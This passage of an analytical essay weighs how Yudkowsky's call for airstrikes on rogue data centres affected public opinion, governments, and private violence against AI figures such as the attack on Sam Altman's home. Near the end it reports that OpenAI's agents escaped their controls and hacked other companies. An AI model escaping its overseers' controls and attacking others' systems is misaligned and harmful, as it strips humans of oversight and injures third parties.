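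Yudkowsky's article combines an extreme aim with a peaceful tactic, writing. Taken at face value, the experiments therefore predict that his call does little or nothing for moderate campaigners and makes his own side much less popular. But neither of the extreme aims in the experiments involved killing anyone. Readers who see the word "airstrike" may think of the article itself as a violent tactic, and then the moderates might get their small gain.

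The experiments also made the two groups easy to tell apart, because people read about one shortly after the other. Simpson and colleagues warn that people might blur the groups together if more time passed between reading about each, and that opponents could cancel or even reverse the benefit by convincing the public that the groups are closely linked. Opponents of AI campaigners could easily find such links. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, took its name from the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that letter, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

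Results from other movements are mixed. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week trying to block the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and found that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil could increase support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, within two weeks. That partly answers the worry about timing, but blocking a road is much less extreme than bombing a building. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes two experiments in which people read fake newspaper articles, one about a protest over sustainable food at a British university (485 participants) and the other about an American campaign against fracking (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first study, while in the second it lowered support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the campaign against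 fracking reacted more strongly to its tactics.

Two of the researchers who ran the 2022 experiments had earlier worked with another colleague on six experiments about movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. They found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The 2022 experiments found no such damage to the wider cause. The only recurring result is that extreme tactics make the people who use them unpopular.

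People who work on AI policy disagree about how much harm Yudkowsky's mention of force did. In one online discussion, a participant recalled others insisting that it was among the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy and repeatedly pointing to posts in which opponents mocked it. A participant from the Washington policy world was puzzled, because there the blunder would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out military force. Another had once shared the worry but thought it had faded, because so many different people now fear AI that each of them can say "I'm not like those folks" and be believed. This is only anecdotal, but it fits the experiments, in which moderates did best when people could see they were separate from the radicals.

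### What the polls can and cannot tell

Many Americans were already uneasy about AI before years of campaigning could have changed their minds. In April 2023, within weeks of the TIME article, the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 46% were somewhat or very concerned, and 40% were not very or not at all concerned.

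In a survey of American adults published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, a combined 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such limits. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reports that 52% of Americans worry about AI. That could include worries about jobs or electricity bills, so the figure doesn't show whether fear of extinction has grown since 2023.

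Yudkowsky relies on such polls too. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that surveys seem to show most people think superintelligence is a terrible idea, so a ban would require little of them. That is reasonable, but the survey questions don't mention force. Someone can oppose building superintelligence without having thought about what to do if Russia builds it anyway. A useful poll would ask the same people whether they support a ban, then whether they would enforce it with sanctions, then with an airstrike on a country that can't hit back, and then with an airstrike on a nuclear-armed country. I expect support would fall at each step, probably sharply at the last.

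To show how the call affects opinion, that poll would also need half its participants to read Yudkowsky's passage before answering. The closest evidence again comes from the radical-flank experiments, which also asked about wider issues, such as eating less meat or supporting climate policies. Reading about a violent group made no difference to those answers. If AI is similar, the call won't change most people's views of superintelligence, whatever they think of bombing data centres.

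### What leaders may take from the call

If the RAND study of preventive attack is right, a leader who learns from Yudkowsky only that AI will soon be immensely powerful may become more willing to attack a rival. A call for airstrikes conveys the stakes better than most arguments do, because the person making it is willing to risk nuclear war over AI.

The TIME article tried to prevent this. It asked governments to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests and to treat anyone who talked of arms races as a fool. VICE thought this an absurd fantasy that ignored hundreds of years of history. Governments can easily ignore that part of the article's advice. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* has the same problem. To show how dangerous AI already is, it describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as able to find critical weaknesses in every operating system and browser, and suggests that in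 the wrong hands it could have taken down the American power grid. Some officials who read that may want to regulate such systems, but others may want to make sure their own country has the best one.

Some evidence suggests that Yudkowsky's warnings have had the second effect. In February 2023, before the TIME article, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this, and he was referring to years of earlier writing, but he took part in the events he described. In his account, people heard that a technology might destroy the world and then decided to build it.

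There is evidence on the other side too, though it comes from Yudkowsky himself. He says he told the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations. He was amazed that his words had "plausibly" had any effect. If they did, the argument that worked was that a ban in one country isn't enough, which can be made without threatening to bomb anyone.

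By 2026 leaders needed little persuading from campaigners that AI was important. Yudkowsky notes that Nvidia had become the most valuable company in the world because demand for its AI chips exceeded what it could make. He probably had the most power to speed up the race when few people took AGI seriously. Many others now say that AGI matters, and he is unusual in also saying that both sides should stop.

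### Whether a writer can prevent a miscalculation

Yudkowsky explicitly mentioned airstrikes partly to prevent a war from starting by miscalculation, with Russia as his example. He has since made the same argument about North Korea. He doubts that North Korea would use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional strike, because doing so would end badly for it.

He supports the case for plain warnings with two wars that he thinks polite language helped to cause. On one view of 1939, Hitler read Britain's warnings about Poland himself, without diplomats to interpret them, and mistook their courtesy for weakness. In 1990 Saddam Hussein apparently misjudged how other countries would respond if he invaded Kuwait. The Kuwait example is better, because a few days before the invasion the American ambassador told Saddam that her government had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait, which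 was certainly unclear. In March 1939, though, Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence. Hitler had watched Britain give way over Czechoslovakia the year before, so he had reasons to doubt the promise however plainly Britain worded it.

In both cases the message that mattered came from a government. A magazine article is evidence that a government is planning a strike only if the article was more likely to appear if such a plan existed. Suppose a foreign ministry puts the chance of such a plan at 2%. Yudkowsky would have written his article either way, so the ministry's estimate should stay at 2%. Now suppose a former official at a think tank publishes a report that proposes preparing for strikes, and that such a report is twice as likely to appear if the government is privately considering them. The ministry should then raise its estimate to about 4%. The numbers are invented, but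 they show why the CNAS report gave China more reason for alarm than the TIME article did, even though the report's language was far more cautious.

A frightened foreign government might read a campaigner's call for airstrikes as official policy and prepare for an attack that nobody was planning. The call would then have caused the kind of miscalculation that Yudkowsky hoped to prevent.

The call may still be useful later. If governments ever negotiate a halt, negotiators will have to decide whether to write down how it will be enforced. MIRI's draft treaty does so, partly because Yudkowsky and his colleagues had already argued for it in public. By then, voters would also have had years to object. This benefit depends on governments taking up the idea, and until they do, the call makes nobody's behaviour more predictable.

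Yudkowsky was misread even though he used plain wording. He complains that opponents invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. He had only one day to write the TIME article, but he thought he had phrased the sentence about airstrikes carefully. "Bombing data centres" fairly describes what the airstrike would do, but it leaves out the circumstances in which the airstrike would happen. That omission matters a good deal if an angry person thinks any data centre is an acceptable target.

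### Threats and attacks by private persons

The clearest case of violence linked to fear of AI is the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Prosecutors allege that a young man from Texas travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning". The document advocated killing AI executives and their investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him.

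Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that a second part of the document was about "our impending extinction". The authorities therefore connect the attack with fear of extinction. The extracts federal prosecutors quoted in their announcement do not mention airstrikes, treaties or Yudkowsky. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* noted soon afterwards that it was unclear what had moved the accused man from online discussion to violence.

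He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges (Associated Press, 2026). His public defender told reporters in April that he was going through a mental health crisis, and called the case a "property crime, at best" (Associated Press, 2026). His parents said that his mental health problems had begun only recently and that he had never harmed anyone. The district attorney denied that her office had overcharged him.

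Other incidents are harder to interpret. Two days after the fire, somebody in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, reports that the authorities attributed the fire to hatred of AI, but gives no such motive for the apparent shooting. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place because callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

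In South Korea, police raided a man's home after he told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he would blow up the company's headquarters. He was apparently joking, out of frustration with its answers, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Counting all these incidents as violence inspired by warnings about extinction would give too high a total.

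The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported PauseAI as saying that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group said that none explicitly called for violence, though somebody had flagged one as ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

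Goldman quotes two researchers who disagree about how much blame the movement deserves. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of it, argues that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, we shouldn't be surprised if someone goes to extremes. She thinks this rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even if it never calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can also breed resentment, as it did with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century after nobody listened to them.

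Weiss-Blatt objects to the prediction of doom, not to the passage about airstrikes. Somebody who believed that AI would soon kill everyone might turn violent after reading only a request for a six-month pause. The passage about airstrikes could make violence more likely by suggesting that destroying data centres is justified. It could also make violence less likely by giving frightened people a plan that only governments can carry out. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly said that protest gives people "something other than violence to do". There have been too few cases, and the motives are too uncertain, to tell which effect is larger.

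### Whether the line between law and violence holds

One of Yudkowsky's arguments against private violence rests on his distinction between lawful and unlawful force. If anyone with a grievance might attack, nobody can learn what to avoid doing. He wants Altman to have no reason to fear "fire in the night", or anything else except his country, state, county and city.

His second argument is that private violence wouldn't work. If one executive changed his mind about AI, his company would replace him, and if one company closed, others would buy the chips it had wanted. No single researcher holds the secret to building AI. Shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't help however certain the parents were of the diagnosis.

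His case for airstrikes is consistent with this because the strikes would protect a halt already in force everywhere else, so the destroyed data centre would be the only one breaking it. Without such a halt, destroying one data centre leaves all the others running.

Some readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* found gaps in both arguments. One agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only governments can punish predictably, or that they always do. States can be capricious, and in the English Civil War Parliament used force against Charles I in the name of rules that he was breaking. The history is sound, but it does little to justify an attack by somebody with a Molotov cocktail, who has no parliament behind him and whose victims can't know what would make them safe. The objection is more troubling for a coalition of nuclear powers that bombs a country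 that never agreed to its rules.

Another reader thought the comparison with puppies would not persuade the people who most need persuading. An attacker probably thinks either that removing Altman would gain time, because he is helping to cause the race, or that frightening executives would make their work less attractive. Yudkowsky answers the first idea with his point about replacements. He says less about the second. Fear could make companies more secretive as easily as it could make them stop.

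Yudkowsky also points to evidence that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. A reader who had reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. Others objected that researchers may be reluctant to publish findings that violence works, and that violent groups that win later rewrite their history. These doubts are reasonable for revolutions but weaker for attacks on individuals in a democracy, where campaigners can vote, sue and protest, and where a failed attack gives their opponents an easy argument.

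The remaining charge is "stochastic terrorism", the idea that a speaker who keeps stirring up fear is responsible when an unpredictable listener turns violent. Yudkowsky replies that leaders should and do ask their followers to behave, but that mental illness is too common for any movement to succeed every time. He adds that if fear of one unstable listener kept everyone silent, nobody could warn of any great danger. He is right that such a rule would be foolish, but speakers can still choose their words with such listeners in mind, for example by specifying, whenever they mention force, that governments would be the ones to use it. His TIME article mostly did this, though the short version that spread online did not.

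The attacks may have changed politics more than they changed AI development. The radical-flank experiments suggest that a lone extremist could make PauseAI look more reasonable, but only if the public sees the two as separate. After the fire, however, reporters were asking about the suspect's posts on PauseAI's server. Yudkowsky thinks the violence has already harmed his cause, and he accuses some supporters of faster AI development of goading his side into more violence. Companies have also become more wary. In September 2026, Krištopaitytė reported that Anthropic was developing a system to track anti-AI activism. If such systems treat peaceful critics as suspects, people with serious warnings about AI may find it harder to reach the companies that most need to hear them.

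### From the TIME article to the talks of 2026

Early responses mostly ridiculed the call. VICE accused Yudkowsky of "inventing a monster" and thought it asinine to suppose that one nuclear superpower could convince another to stop working on AI. Yet in May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement that ranked extinction by AI beside nuclear war, so the call had evidently not made the subject too embarrassing for them to discuss. It is less clear that the call helped, because the open letter asking for a six-month pause could equally have encouraged them to sign, and so could ChatGPT, which had made AI front-page news a few months earlier.

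The open letter's influence is easier to trace, since PauseAI took its name from it. The extreme call's influence is easiest to trace in arguments about the call itself, such as the dispute over whether it was an incitement and the CNAS author's unwelcome headlines.

By 2026 milder versions of the idea had support at the top of the AI industry. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for companies and countries to coordinate on the pace of development. Executives had a more direct reason for concern than Yudkowsky's 2023 article, because over the summer OpenAI's agents had escaped their controls and hacked other companies. That was enough to worry them without the article, though a supporter of Yudkowsky could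 say that he had shifted the debate until such proposals sounded moderate.

In September the American and Chinese governments also agreed to a dialogue on AI, four months after their leaders had asked for a channel for talks. VICE was therefore too quick to assume that rivalry would rule out any common ground, although a dialogue is far short of a halt. The talks are also poor evidence that Yudkowsky's call helped. They began without a halt, a coalition or any announced threat to bomb data centres, and two governments that feared each other's AI would have had reason to talk even without his call.
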